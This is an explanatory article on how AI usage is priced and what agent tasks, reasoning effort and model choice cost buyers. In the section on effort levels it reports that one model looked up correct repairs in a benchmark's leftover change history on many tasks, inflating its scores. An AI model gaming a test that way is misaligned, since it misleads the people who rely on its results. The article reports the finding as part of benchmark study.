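# The Economics of Metered AI Usage: Subscription Caps, Token Prices and Value for Money Against Human Work

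## How is AI usage counted and charged for?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run these models in data centres and sell access to them. Software developers connect their own programs to a model through an application programming interface (API), and the provider bills them for both the text they send and the text the model generates. Individuals, and many offices, often buy a subscription to an app such as ChatGPT or Claude instead. They pay a fixed monthly fee and reach a usage limit if they use the app heavily.

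People now give AI models work that they would otherwise do themselves or pay someone else to do. To compare the AI with the human alternative, they need to know what the AI's share of the work cost, which they can't read directly from the monthly fee or a model's published price.

### Tokens

Providers count text in tokens. *Models & Pricing*, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A short common word usually takes one token and a long rare word takes several. Kimi's *Model Pricing*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, estimates that a token is roughly three to four characters of ordinary English. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF about 125,000. Providers also convert images and sound into tokens,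 each using its own rules.

Du (2026) points out in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that nobody can store or resell a token. That helps explain why sellers can charge very different amounts for the same computation. A subscriber with unused allowance has no easy way to sell it to a developer who is paying full price.

A bill distinguishes four kinds of token.

- **Input tokens** are everything the model receives. That means the user's question, but also the developer's instructions, any attached documents, the earlier conversation, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. This last item can be large. Giving a Claude model Anthropic's browser tool adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request before the user has typed a word. When an AI agent works through many steps, its input also grows as it goes.
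- **Cached input tokens** are input that the provider has processed recently and kept. If a new request opens with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses the stored version and charges a fraction of the input price.
- **Output tokens** are the text the model generates. They cost three to five times as much as input at the major providers. A model can process its input in parallel but has to generate output one token after another, which occupies the hardware for longer.
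- **Reasoning tokens** are output that the model generates on the way to its answer. The buyer often never sees them, but pays the output price for them all the same: Google labels its output price as "including thinking tokens".

### The bill for one request

OpenAI tells customers to apply the right rate to each category of token and add up the results. With prices per million tokens, that gives:

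bill = (input × input price + cached input × cached price + (visible output + reasoning) × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a user sends a document and a question totaling 20,000 tokens, and the model generates 4,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 1,000-token answer. At the prices Anthropic listed for Claude Opus 4.8, one of its earlier models, input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25 per million.

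| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 20,000 | $5 | $0.100 |
| Reasoning | 4,000 | $25 | $0.100 |
| Visible answer | 1,000 | $25 | $0.025 |
| Total | 25,000 | | $0.225 |

Output makes up a fifth of the tokens and 56 percent of the bill. The text the user reads accounts for 11 percent of the bill. If the model had generated twice as much reasoning before the same answer, the bill would have been $0.325, and the user would have seen no difference.

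Caching changes only the input charge. If 18,000 of the input tokens came from the cache at $0.50 per million, the input would cost $0.019 and the whole request $0.144, not counting the cost of storing the text in the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour, so caching text that is never reused costs more than not caching it. Reading the text back costs a tenth of the input price on most models. If sending a prompt once without caching costs 1 unit, sending it twice costs 2 units. With the five-minute cache, two sends cost 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 units, so caching saves money from the first reuse. With the one-hour cache, they cost 2.1 units, so caching saves money only from the second reuse.

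Some charges are not based on tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI each charge $10 per thousand web searches, in addition to charging for the tokens that the results add. Anthropic also charges $0.08 per hour of running time for agents that run on its own servers. Anthropic's sample bill for an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5, using 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, is $0.58. Reading 40,000 of those input tokens from the cache lowers the bill to about $0.43.

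None of these charges depends on the quality of the answer. Google waives the charge when a request fails with an error, but since 13 November 2026 it has made an exception for Gemini 4. It can charge for a reply that has passed 32,000 tokens even if the connection times out before the reply is complete.

### List prices in late 2026

The list price is the published rate per million tokens for use through the API. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, and the Anthropic and DeepSeek price pages. The last column shows what the request worked out above would cost with each model, with nothing cached.

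| Model | Provider and date | Input | Cached input | Output | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, 25 Nov | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $0.360 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, 21 Nov | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $0.360 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google Cloud, from 1 Dec | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.180 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google Cloud, 30 Nov | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $0.135 |
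| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI, 21 Nov | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.090 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (peak hours) | DeepSeek, 8 Sept | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $0.046 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | Anthropic, 25 Nov | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.005 |

The last column compares only prices. It assumes that every model would use the same number of tokens, which in practice they don't.

The table's prices need careful reading. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same prices except in the cached column, where Astra costs twice as much. That difference matters in long sessions that reread the same material many times. Haiku's low price applies only to prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that, Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole request, so one extra token raises the input cost from one cent to five. Gemini 4 Carbon cost half as much on 30 November as on 1 December, because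 Google had been returning half of customers' spending as credits. Anthropic states in its rate card that a promotional price is not a list price, and it is sensible to treat Google's offer the same way.

Sellers can also change what customers pay without changing the base price. Anthropic kept the base price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but lowered a separate charge, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic now lists cached input on Fable 5.1 at $0.25 per million tokens, compared with $1 under its usual rule of charging one-tenth of the input price. The base price fell only with the next version, to $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

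Buyers who can wait pay less. Anthropic takes 50 percent off batch requests, which it processes in bulk with no promise of an immediate reply, and OpenAI and Google also publish half-price rates. Moonshot charges 60 percent of its standard price for batches. As of September, DeepSeek charges half price outside seven peak hours on weekdays, which match the working day in Beijing. Faster service costs more, and Anthropic's fast mode generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price. Some of these adjustments can be combined. On Fable 5.2, batched, cached input tokens cost $0.10 per million and fast output tokens cost $80 per million, an 800-fold difference.

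An open-weight model can have several prices, because its developer publishes the trained model and any company with the hardware can run it and set its own price. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud company, reported in October that DeepSeek charged $1.20 per million output tokens at peak for its newer low-cost model, V4.1 Flash. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists peak output prices from $0.42 to $1.20 across nine hosts of that model, so a list price quoted for the model is one host's price.

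Over a longer period, prices have dropped a lot, but unevenly. Du compares OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, but GPT-3 was the only product of its day, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the cheapest in a much larger range. Du also fitted a steady rate of decline to the most expensive models, which explained about 3 percent of the variation in their prices. Prices for the best models haven't fallen smoothly, and new ones keep arriving near the top of the range.

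### Ways of paying

Paying the list price is the simplest arrangement. The developer pays for each token, sometimes from a prepaid balance, and owes nothing in a month without use. The developer cannot know exactly what a request will cost until the model has finished, because the amount of output and reasoning varies.

With a capped flat subscription, the subscriber knows the fee but not exactly how much work it will buy. Kimi sells its K3 model both by subscription and through an API. Its undated price guide lists monthly plans at $19, $39, $99 and $199, and API prices of $3 for input and $15 for output. At those API prices the example request costs $0.135, so $19 would pay for about 140 of them. Someone who sends more than that in a month would spend less on the $19 plan, provided the cap allows it. Below the cap, another request uses some of the allowance but adds nothing to the bill.

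Other sellers meter usage within the subscription. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, used to limit its Copilot coding assistant by counting certain requests, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same (GitHub, 2026). Since 1 June 2026, each monthly plan has come with credits equal to its price, $10 of credits for a $10 plan and $39 for a $39 plan, and usage draws them down at API rates. That $10 covers about 44 requests like the example. For metered work, the plan is therefore close to a prepayment at list price, and a subscriber who leaves half the credits unused has in effect paid double the list price for what they used. Simple code completions don't use credits, which benefits people who mostly want those. Companies can pool credits across their staff, so that light users offset heavy ones. When the pool runs out, the company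 can either pay the published rates or stop.

Large companies can also get lower rates by committing to a level of spending. Google Cloud sells these discounts as Flexible Savings Plans. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts and private offers with individual customers. Published prices therefore overstate what some of the biggest buyers pay, and outsiders can't see by how much.

With payment per completed result, the buyer pays a fixed fee for each outcome, such as a customer complaint that the AI resolves without help from staff. The seller bears the cost of failed attempts and long reasoning. The contract has to define when a result counts as complete, which is difficult because a customer who gives up and closes the chat may look just like one whose problem was solved.

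These schemes charge for different things, which makes it easy to confuse three quantities. The price per token is the rate on the provider's page, such as $25 per million tokens. The cost per task is all the money spent to finish one job, which is $0.225 in the example if one request is enough, and more if someone has to try again or check the answer. The value of the result is what the finished work is worth to the person who wanted it, and it isn't shown on any bill. A change in one doesn't necessarily change the others. Tokens from Fable 5.2 cost 20 percent less than tokens from Fable 5.1, but a job gets 20 percent cheaper only if the newer model uses the same number of tokens. At any token price, a wrong summary of a contract costs as much to generate as a correct one of the same length.

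## Why does a task done by an AI agent cost so much more than a chat?

A single request to a strong model costs cents, or a few tens of cents. An AI agent is a program that lets a model work on a job in steps, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web. It may need dozens of requests to finish one task, and each request is longer than the one before because the agent resends everything that has happened so far.

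### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a task. Codex sends the model a prompt with its instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it requests a tool, Codex runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Codex resends the earlier steps so that every request is complete in itself, partly to serve customers who don't let OpenAI store their data.

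Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* follows one small repair through this loop. A programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The model reads the test file, reads the code that the test checks, edits that code, runs the test, and writes a short summary. This takes five requests to the model, each containing the entire conversation up to that point. On a typical turn, tens of thousands of tokens go in and a few hundred come out.

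A chat app also resends the conversation, but a person usually adds a few sentences at a time and stops after a handful of messages. An agent repeatedly adds whole files and test logs, with nobody typing in between.

### Adding up the input

Call one request and its reply a turn. Suppose the first request contains S tokens and every turn adds d tokens of new text to the history. Turn 1 sends S tokens, turn 2 sends S + d, and turn n sends S + (n − 1)d. Adding up all n turns gives:

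total input = n × S + d × n(n − 1)/2

The first term is the starting material, which the agent sends to the model n times. The second term is the text added during the task. The agent resends text from the first turn n − 1 times, text from the second turn n − 2 times, and so on.

A 40-turn job that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn sends 2.36 million input tokens, 800,000 for the starting material and 1.56 million for the accumulated history. At $5 per million, the price of Claude Opus 4.8, that costs $11.80. Only 98,000 of those tokens are distinct text, and the agent sends each of them 24 times on average. A five-message chat that starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 500 per message sends 10,000 tokens, which costs five cents.

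Because the second term grows with the square of n, long sessions get expensive quickly. Doubling the job to 80 turns more than triples the total, to 7.92 million tokens. Splitting the original 40 turns into two sessions of 20 lowers the total to 1.56 million, as long as the second session doesn't need what the agent learned in the first. This is why Anthropic advises programmers to clear the conversation between unrelated tasks.

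### What caching does to the bill

Almost nobody pays $11.80 for that job, because providers discount text they have just processed. If re-read text costs a tenth of the input price, the 98,000 new tokens cost $0.49 and the 2.26 million re-read tokens cost $1.13, or about $1.60 in total. Anthropic also charges for storing the new text, which raises the total to $1.74 with five-minute storage or $2.11 with one-hour storage. Both Anthropic and OpenAI charge 1.25 times the input price for short storage.

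The discount on re-reading has since grown on newer models. OpenAI charged a tenth of the input price for cached text on GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. On GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, it charges a twentieth, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Anthropic charges a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. The table shows the input bill for the 40-turn job at late November prices, including the short-storage charge for new text.

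| Model | No caching | New text | Re-read text | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $11.80 | $0.61 | $1.13 | $1.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9.44 | $0.49 | $0.45 | $0.94 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $18.88 | $0.98 | $0.45 | $1.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18.88 | $0.98 | $0.90 | $1.88 |

Fable 5.2 costs 60 percent more per input token than Opus 4.8 but is still cheaper for this job. The September cut in Fable 5.1's re-reading price lowers the input bill for the same job from $3.49 to $1.79.

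Bolin points out that with caching, the computing work grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The bill still has a squared term, though a smaller one, because providers charge a discounted rate for every re-read token. OpenAI also charges double for the whole input once a request to GPT-6.2 Astra passes 272,000 tokens. The job above would pass that point on turn 128, and every later turn would be charged at the higher rate.

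The discount covers only text that matches from the start, so a change near the front makes the provider process everything after it again. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed some add-on tools in an inconsistent order, causing cache misses. In Claude Code, switching models or changing the reasoning effort mid-conversation loses the cache, as does taking a long enough break. Anthropic keeps the cache for an hour on a subscription, but by default for only five minutes when the customer pays by the token.

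On turn 40 of the example, the input for an Opus 4.8 request costs about six cents with a working cache and 61 cents without one.

Agents can also shorten the history. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that keeps the gist, and Claude Code has a similar command. This lowers the cost of every later turn, but the summary itself costs money and the new history has to be cached from scratch. An agent can also give a job that would clutter its history to a second agent with a separate one. Only the answer returns to the first agent, though the second may have to re-read files that the first has already read.

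### What agents do with the tokens

The formula assumes that every turn is useful and adds the same amount, but real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. In April, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured token use by eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba for *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* Each model tried all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. The problems are real issues from public software projects, with tests that check the repair. All eight models are now at least a generation old, so the ratios are probably more useful than the raw token counts.

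The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per problem as a multi-message chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question that the model answers by reasoning alone. Input made up most of the cost, even with caching. Bai and colleagues broke down the spending of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that re-read tokens, though cheap, were the largest cost at every stage of the work. Re-reading added a steady amount to the cost of each turn, and costs spiked when the agent opened new files or ran tests and added the results to its history.

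Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, found a different split in August with Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. Output made up only 2.7 percent of the tokens but 51 percent of the cost, while re-read text made up roughly 36 percent of the cost. I don't think the two results conflict, given the prices.

On Opus 4.8, an output token costs 50 times as much as a re-read token, so re-reading costs more than writing only on turns where the history is more than 50 times as long as the reply. Smékal's percentages imply the same price ratio, and the agent in those runs re-read about 35 tokens for each one it generated, so output cost more. In a long session with short replies, re-reading costs more. On Fable 5.2 the ratio is 200 to 1, so output costs more in all but very long sessions.

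Spending more tokens on a problem didn't reliably help. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at a problem by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive attempts, the agents reopened or re-edited files much more often. This doesn't prove that the extra spending caused the failures, since an agent that has gone wrong will also run up a large bill, but a high bill is at least not a sign of careful work.

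The cost of a task was also only weakly related to how hard it looked to people. Professional developers had estimated how long each problem would take to fix, and the rank correlation between their estimates and the tokens used was 0.32 (Kendall's measure, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). About 7 percent of the problems they expected to fix in under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour, and about 11 percent of the over-an-hour problems used fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute problem.

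### How much the instructions matter

Smékal kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. The study used five problems from SWE-bench Verified, with twelve versions of the instructions for each, three levels of reasoning effort and fifteen repeats of each combination, for a total of 2,700 runs. The full instructions had eight parts, including the requirements, some edge cases and concrete examples of what the software should do after the fix. The barest ordinary version had only a heading and a short prose description of what the user needed.

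Cutting the full instructions down to that prose account raised spending by 29.7 percent on average, and the agents took 16.4 percent more turns to succeed. The share of problems they solved didn't measurably change. The spending estimate is rough because it comes from only five problems. Its 90 percent interval runs from 5.1 to 58.7 percent, and a 95 percent interval just includes zero. One problem accounts for much of the average. Spending rose by 13 to 24 percent on the other four and by 115 percent on that one, where the short version saved 471 tokens of instructions.

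Longer instructions weren't always better. Removing any one of five parts, such as the list of assumptions, made no difference that Smékal could distinguish from noise. Concrete examples mattered most on their own. The raw output of the failing test, with no explanation, was the cheapest version on four of the five problems at low reasoning effort. An agent seems to save money when it knows exactly which cases have to pass, because it has less to search for. The savings shrink at the highest effort setting, where the model reasons at length whatever the instructions contain.

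Better instructions lowered the average cost of a run but didn't make costs more consistent. With the same instructions and settings, the cost of reruns still typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If the usual cost is $1.00, about two runs in three will cost between $0.75 and $1.34.

Bai and colleagues' much-quoted figure of 30 is the largest gap they saw between two runs of the same problem. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal's spread of 1.34 fits that average well, since it implies that the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times the cheapest. But that spread would almost never produce a 30-fold gap, so a small number of runs must go wrong in some way that the ordinary variation doesn't capture. A budget needs to allow for both the ordinary variation and these rare runs.

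### Quoting a price in advance

When a contractor who works with a coding agent prices a bug fix, their sense of how hard the bug is won't help much, because difficulty is only weakly related to how many tokens the agent uses.

Asking the agent to predict its own token use is not much better. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the project and run the existing tests, then asked it to estimate how many tokens the repair would take. The correlation between estimated and actual use reached 0.39 at best, and every model guessed too low, especially on input tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on estimating the job as on doing it, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6 percent as much.

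Running the job once gives a better estimate of its cost. Without any measurement, Smékal's predictions for an unfamiliar problem were typically off by 161 percent. After one trial run at low effort, which cost 11 cents, the typical error fell to 36 percent. Even then, a budget had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover nine cases out of ten, and ten trial runs only reduced that to 1.7. These errors are for the average cost of a setup, so the cost of a single run can be further from the prediction. A trial run is also an attempt at the whole task, so the agent may already have finished a one-off job before the contractor can quote a price for it. The method makes more sense for work that comes back regularly.

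A forecast can also improve while the agent works. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trained a statistical model on records of past agent runs to predict the final token count, updating the prediction after every step. In tests on six models and four sets of tasks, its error before the start was on average 2 percent higher than that of the best competing method. Once steps had been completed, its error was 28 percent lower. Most of what determines the bill seems to emerge during the run, when the agent finds out what is in the files and whether its first idea works. The updated forecast helps someone decide whether to let an agent continue, but the contractor has already named a price by then.

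Costs are easier to predict over many jobs, because random differences average out. With a spread of 1.34, the cost of one run has a standard deviation of about 30 percent of its mean, but for the average cost of 100 similar, independent jobs the figure is about 3 percent. In August 2026 Anthropic put the average cost of Claude Code in companies at about $13 per developer per active day, with 90 percent of users below $30, and advised new customers to estimate their spending from a small pilot group. A firm can budget on figures like these even though it can't predict the cost of fixing a particular bug. Averaging doesn't correct bias, however. If a firm bases its prices on estimates that are always too low, it will lose money even over many jobs.

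### Who pays when the run fails

Unless the seller charges only for completed results, a failed run adds to the buyer's bill or uses up part of their subscription allowance. A seller who charges only for completed results has to cover the cost of failed runs by charging more for successful ones.

Failed runs tend to cost more than successful ones. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight models solved with 100 that none of them did, and the models generally used more tokens on the unsolved problems. The difference was under half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models can't reliably recognise a hopeless task, so they keep searching, retrying and re-reading. A buyer who assumes that failed runs cost the same as successful ones will therefore underestimate the cost of retrying. If every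 run costs $2 and four out of five succeed, a buyer who tries again after each failure spends an average of $2.50 per success. If failed runs cost $4 each, the average rises to $3, not counting the time spent checking the work.

A limit on turns or spending can control costs, but it also cuts off runs that would have succeeded. Smékal first stopped every run at 60 turns, which ended 112 of them early, more often those with sparse instructions. When Smékal repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, 108 succeeded. On Bai and colleagues' 100 unsolved problems, however, stopping early would have saved money every time. The person setting the limit usually doesn't know whether the agent can solve the problem. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by basing the limit on a running forecast. When they replayed recorded runs, this approach used 21 percent fewer tokens than a fixed budget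 while letting the same share of runs finish.

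## Why can a model with a lower token price cost more?

A price list gives the price per token but not the number of tokens a model will use. Two models can differ much more in the number of tokens they use on a question than in their price per token, so the one with the lower list price can cost more for the same work. This is called a price reversal.

Ignoring input costs, if model A charges $3 per million output tokens and model B charges $14, A still costs more on any question where it generates more than about 4.7 times as many tokens as B.

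### One question, two bills

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. In the question, a lottery player picks four numbers out of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both reached the correct answer, 116, by much the same method. The prices are from February 2026.

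| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Visible answer tokens | 562 | 586 |
| All output tokens | 1,023 | 12,335 |
| Cost of output | $0.0143 | $0.0370 |

Gemini 3 Flash generated 12 times as many output tokens at about a fifth of the price per token, so its answer cost roughly two and a half times as much. The question is so short that input tokens add almost nothing to either cost, and the two visible answers are nearly the same length.

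### How often reversals happen

In March 2026 Chen and colleagues ran eight models on about 11,900 questions in nine sets, covering mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They compared every pair of models on each set, using the sum of a model's input and output token prices as its list price. The revised version in May covered 12 tasks, including some for agents, and made 336 comparisons. The model with the lower list price cost more in 32 percent of them. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80 percent below that of GPT-5.4 but cost 38 percent more across all the tasks.

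The March figure was lower, at 55 reversals in 252 comparisons, or 21.8 percent. The agent tasks probably account for some of the increase, but it isn't clear how much because the models also changed between versions.

The March version lists each model's cost on each task. The largest reversal was a 28-fold gap on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash cost $219 for 3,000 questions and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $7.84, although Haiku's list price was 1.7 times as high. However, Chen and colleagues ran Haiku without its extended reasoning mode, while Gemini 3 Flash always reasons. Among models that reasoned, the largest reversal was an 8.9-fold gap on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $367 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41, although Opus's list price was more than twice as high.

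Haiku was one of the two models in 25 of the 55 reversals. Without it, the rate falls to 30 reversals in 189 comparisons, or 16 percent. Many of the remaining reversals are between models with almost the same list price. Gemini 3.1 Pro ($14.00 for input and output together) cost more than GPT-5.2 ($15.75) on all nine tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash ($3.50) cost more than Kimi K2.5 ($3.60) on seven. A buyer who treated those prices as roughly equal wouldn't have been badly misled. Excluding those two pairs as well leaves 14 reversals in 171 comparisons, or 8 percent.

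Some of these 14 mistakes are expensive, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro's list price was less than half that of Claude Opus 4.6, but it cost more on four of the nine tasks and more in total, at $1,169 compared with $768.

List price is therefore a rough guide to cost. It correctly predicted which of two models would cost less to run 78 percent of the time in March and 68 percent in May, compared with 50 percent by chance. MiniMax M2.5, the cheapest model by list price, was also the cheapest to run on eight of the nine March tasks. But no fixed correction turns list price into cost, because which model costs less depends on the task. Opus 4.6 was cheaper than GPT-5.2 on SimpleQA ($41 against $69) and more expensive on AIME ($9.45 against $6.19).

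Chen and colleagues compared the models' costs without counting how many answers were right, so a model that looks overpriced may have given more accurate answers because it used more tokens.

### The share of the bill that goes to reasoning

*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) defines reasoning cost share as the cost of reasoning tokens divided by the total cost of input, reasoning and visible output. Chen and colleagues' March totals give this share for five models.

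| Model | Output price per million | Reasoning tokens | Cost of reasoning | Total cost | Reasoning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3 | 208.7 million | $626 | $643 | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3 | 91.6 million | $275 | $290 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | 91.9 million | $1,103 | $1,169 | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | 34.1 million | $477 | $527 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | 24.2 million | $605 | $768 | 79% |

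Gemini 3 Flash generated 8.6 times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.6. Opus's output price was 8.3 times as high, so the two models' reasoning cost about the same.

To check whether reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues set the price of reasoning tokens to zero for every model and recalculated the costs. The average number of reversals per task fell by 70 percent, from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs. The rank correlation between list price and cost rose from 0.563 to 0.873, and it improved on all nine tasks. This is an accounting exercise, since the models would have given different answers with reasoning actually turned off, but it shows that list prices would rank models by cost fairly well if buyers didn't pay for reasoning tokens. The remaining reversals come from differences in visible answer length and in how input tokens are counted for each model.

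A high reasoning share is worthwhile if the reasoning improves the answers, which depends on the kind of task. Wani and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo compared models with and without reasoning in 151 runs on seven tests. They divided the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, by the factor by which reasoning multiplied the generated tokens. A five-point gain for five times the tokens scores 1, which they treat as break-even. That threshold is a convention, because a percentage point is worth much more in some jobs than in others.

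On this measure, reasoning helped most on contest mathematics and programming, where each step constrains the next. It helped little on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests what a model already knows, because extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Chen and colleagues also found the most reversals on MMLU-Pro, in 32 percent of pairs, and reasoning there made up as much as 97.9 percent of some models' output. The models seem to do a lot of reasoning on such questions for little benefit.

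Reasoning makes up a smaller share of the bill for agents, because re-sent input takes up so much of it, and the number of turns also matters. In the May revision, Chen and colleagues divided the cost differences among possible causes using the Shapley value, a game theory method that credits each factor with its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The two main causes were reasoning tokens and turns. One model could use ten times as many reasoning tokens as another on the same question, or take ten times as many turns.

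Comparing the cost of two models takes more than a few questions, because token use varies between runs of the same question. Chen and colleagues ran each AIME question six times on each of three of the models. The run with the most reasoning tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, on average, and 9.7 times as many in the worst case. Question length barely helped predict the cost. Looking up what similar questions had cost reduced the prediction error by 23 percent, but little of that improvement came from the models whose costs varied most.

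### The same model at different effort levels

Many providers let the buyer set a model's reasoning effort, which controls how much computation it spends on a request. The levels are usually called something like low, medium, high, extra high and max, and some models also allow "none". The price per token is the same at every level, so the setting changes the bill only by changing how many tokens the model uses.

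Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured the effect in October on eight models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Two of their four tests, the 2026 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, consist of single questions. The other two test agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands in Terminal-Bench and repair software in SWE-Bench Pro.

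To separate the cost of effort from its benefits, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level. For these tasks, spending more than the low level required brought no benefit. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. Across all the models and tests, the top level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

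Reasoning tokens explain only part of Sol's cost increase. The agent made 14.7 requests per task at low effort and 28.4 at extra high, and the charge for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60, which accounts for 44 percent of the increase. At high effort the agent checked its work more often and re-sent a growing history with each request.

Sol also looked up some of the answers. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves the software's change history in place, and that history sometimes contains the correct repair. Sol read the repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra high. The dollar figures above come from this version, so some of the money spent at the top setting probably went on looking up the solution. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's success rate at extra high fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. A buyer who relied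 on the original scores would have overestimated the value of the top setting.

Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 requests instead of 5.4. Turning reasoning off eliminated the reasoning tokens, but input costs rose twelvefold, from about 0.2 cents to 2.6 cents per task. A little reasoning at the start seems to save an agent a lot of trial and error.

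### What the extra effort buys

Higher effort often solves more tasks in total. When Sun and colleagues raised the open-weight model Inkling from low to medium effort on the science questions, it solved 21 that it had not solved at low, but failed all four attempts on five that it had, for a net gain of 16.

On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed at its highest effort level on at least one task that it had solved at its lowest. Sol did worse at extra high than at high, losing eight tasks and gaining five, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. Most of this may be luck. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per level, and when they repeated a different set of tasks four times, such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. More effort probably doesn't make a model worse at particular tasks, but a buyer who pays for it can still see a run fail on a task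 that the cheaper run would have solved.

The gains also shrink at the highest effort settings. Wani and colleagues found that moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra high effort added 0.3 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 1.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. In some other comparisons, accuracy fell as effort rose.

### Starting low

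Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, an economist's term for something whose necessity the buyer can't judge even after using it. Car repair is a standard example, because the driver can tell that the car now runs but not whether it needed the new part. A buyer who gets a correct answer at extra high effort can't tell whether low effort would also have produced it. The buyer could find out by running the task again at low effort, but by then they have already paid for the first answer and rarely have a reason to pay for another.

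Asking the model to choose an effort level doesn't solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues had models pick one from the task description, the results were not consistently better than choosing at random.

Their alternative is to run each task at the lowest effort, check the result, and rerun it at the highest effort only if the check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, this cut the typical model's bill by 25.3 percent on AIME, 41.5 percent on the science questions and 15.5 percent on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, counting both attempts when there were two. The method solved at least as many tasks for every model on every test. On Terminal-Bench it raised the success rate for all eight models but lowered the bill for only four. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0 to 84.3 percent while its cost fell by 30.5 percent.

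Some of that improvement comes from a second attempt, which the runs at fixed top effort didn't get. A buyer who ran the top level twice might also solve more tasks, but would pay much more.

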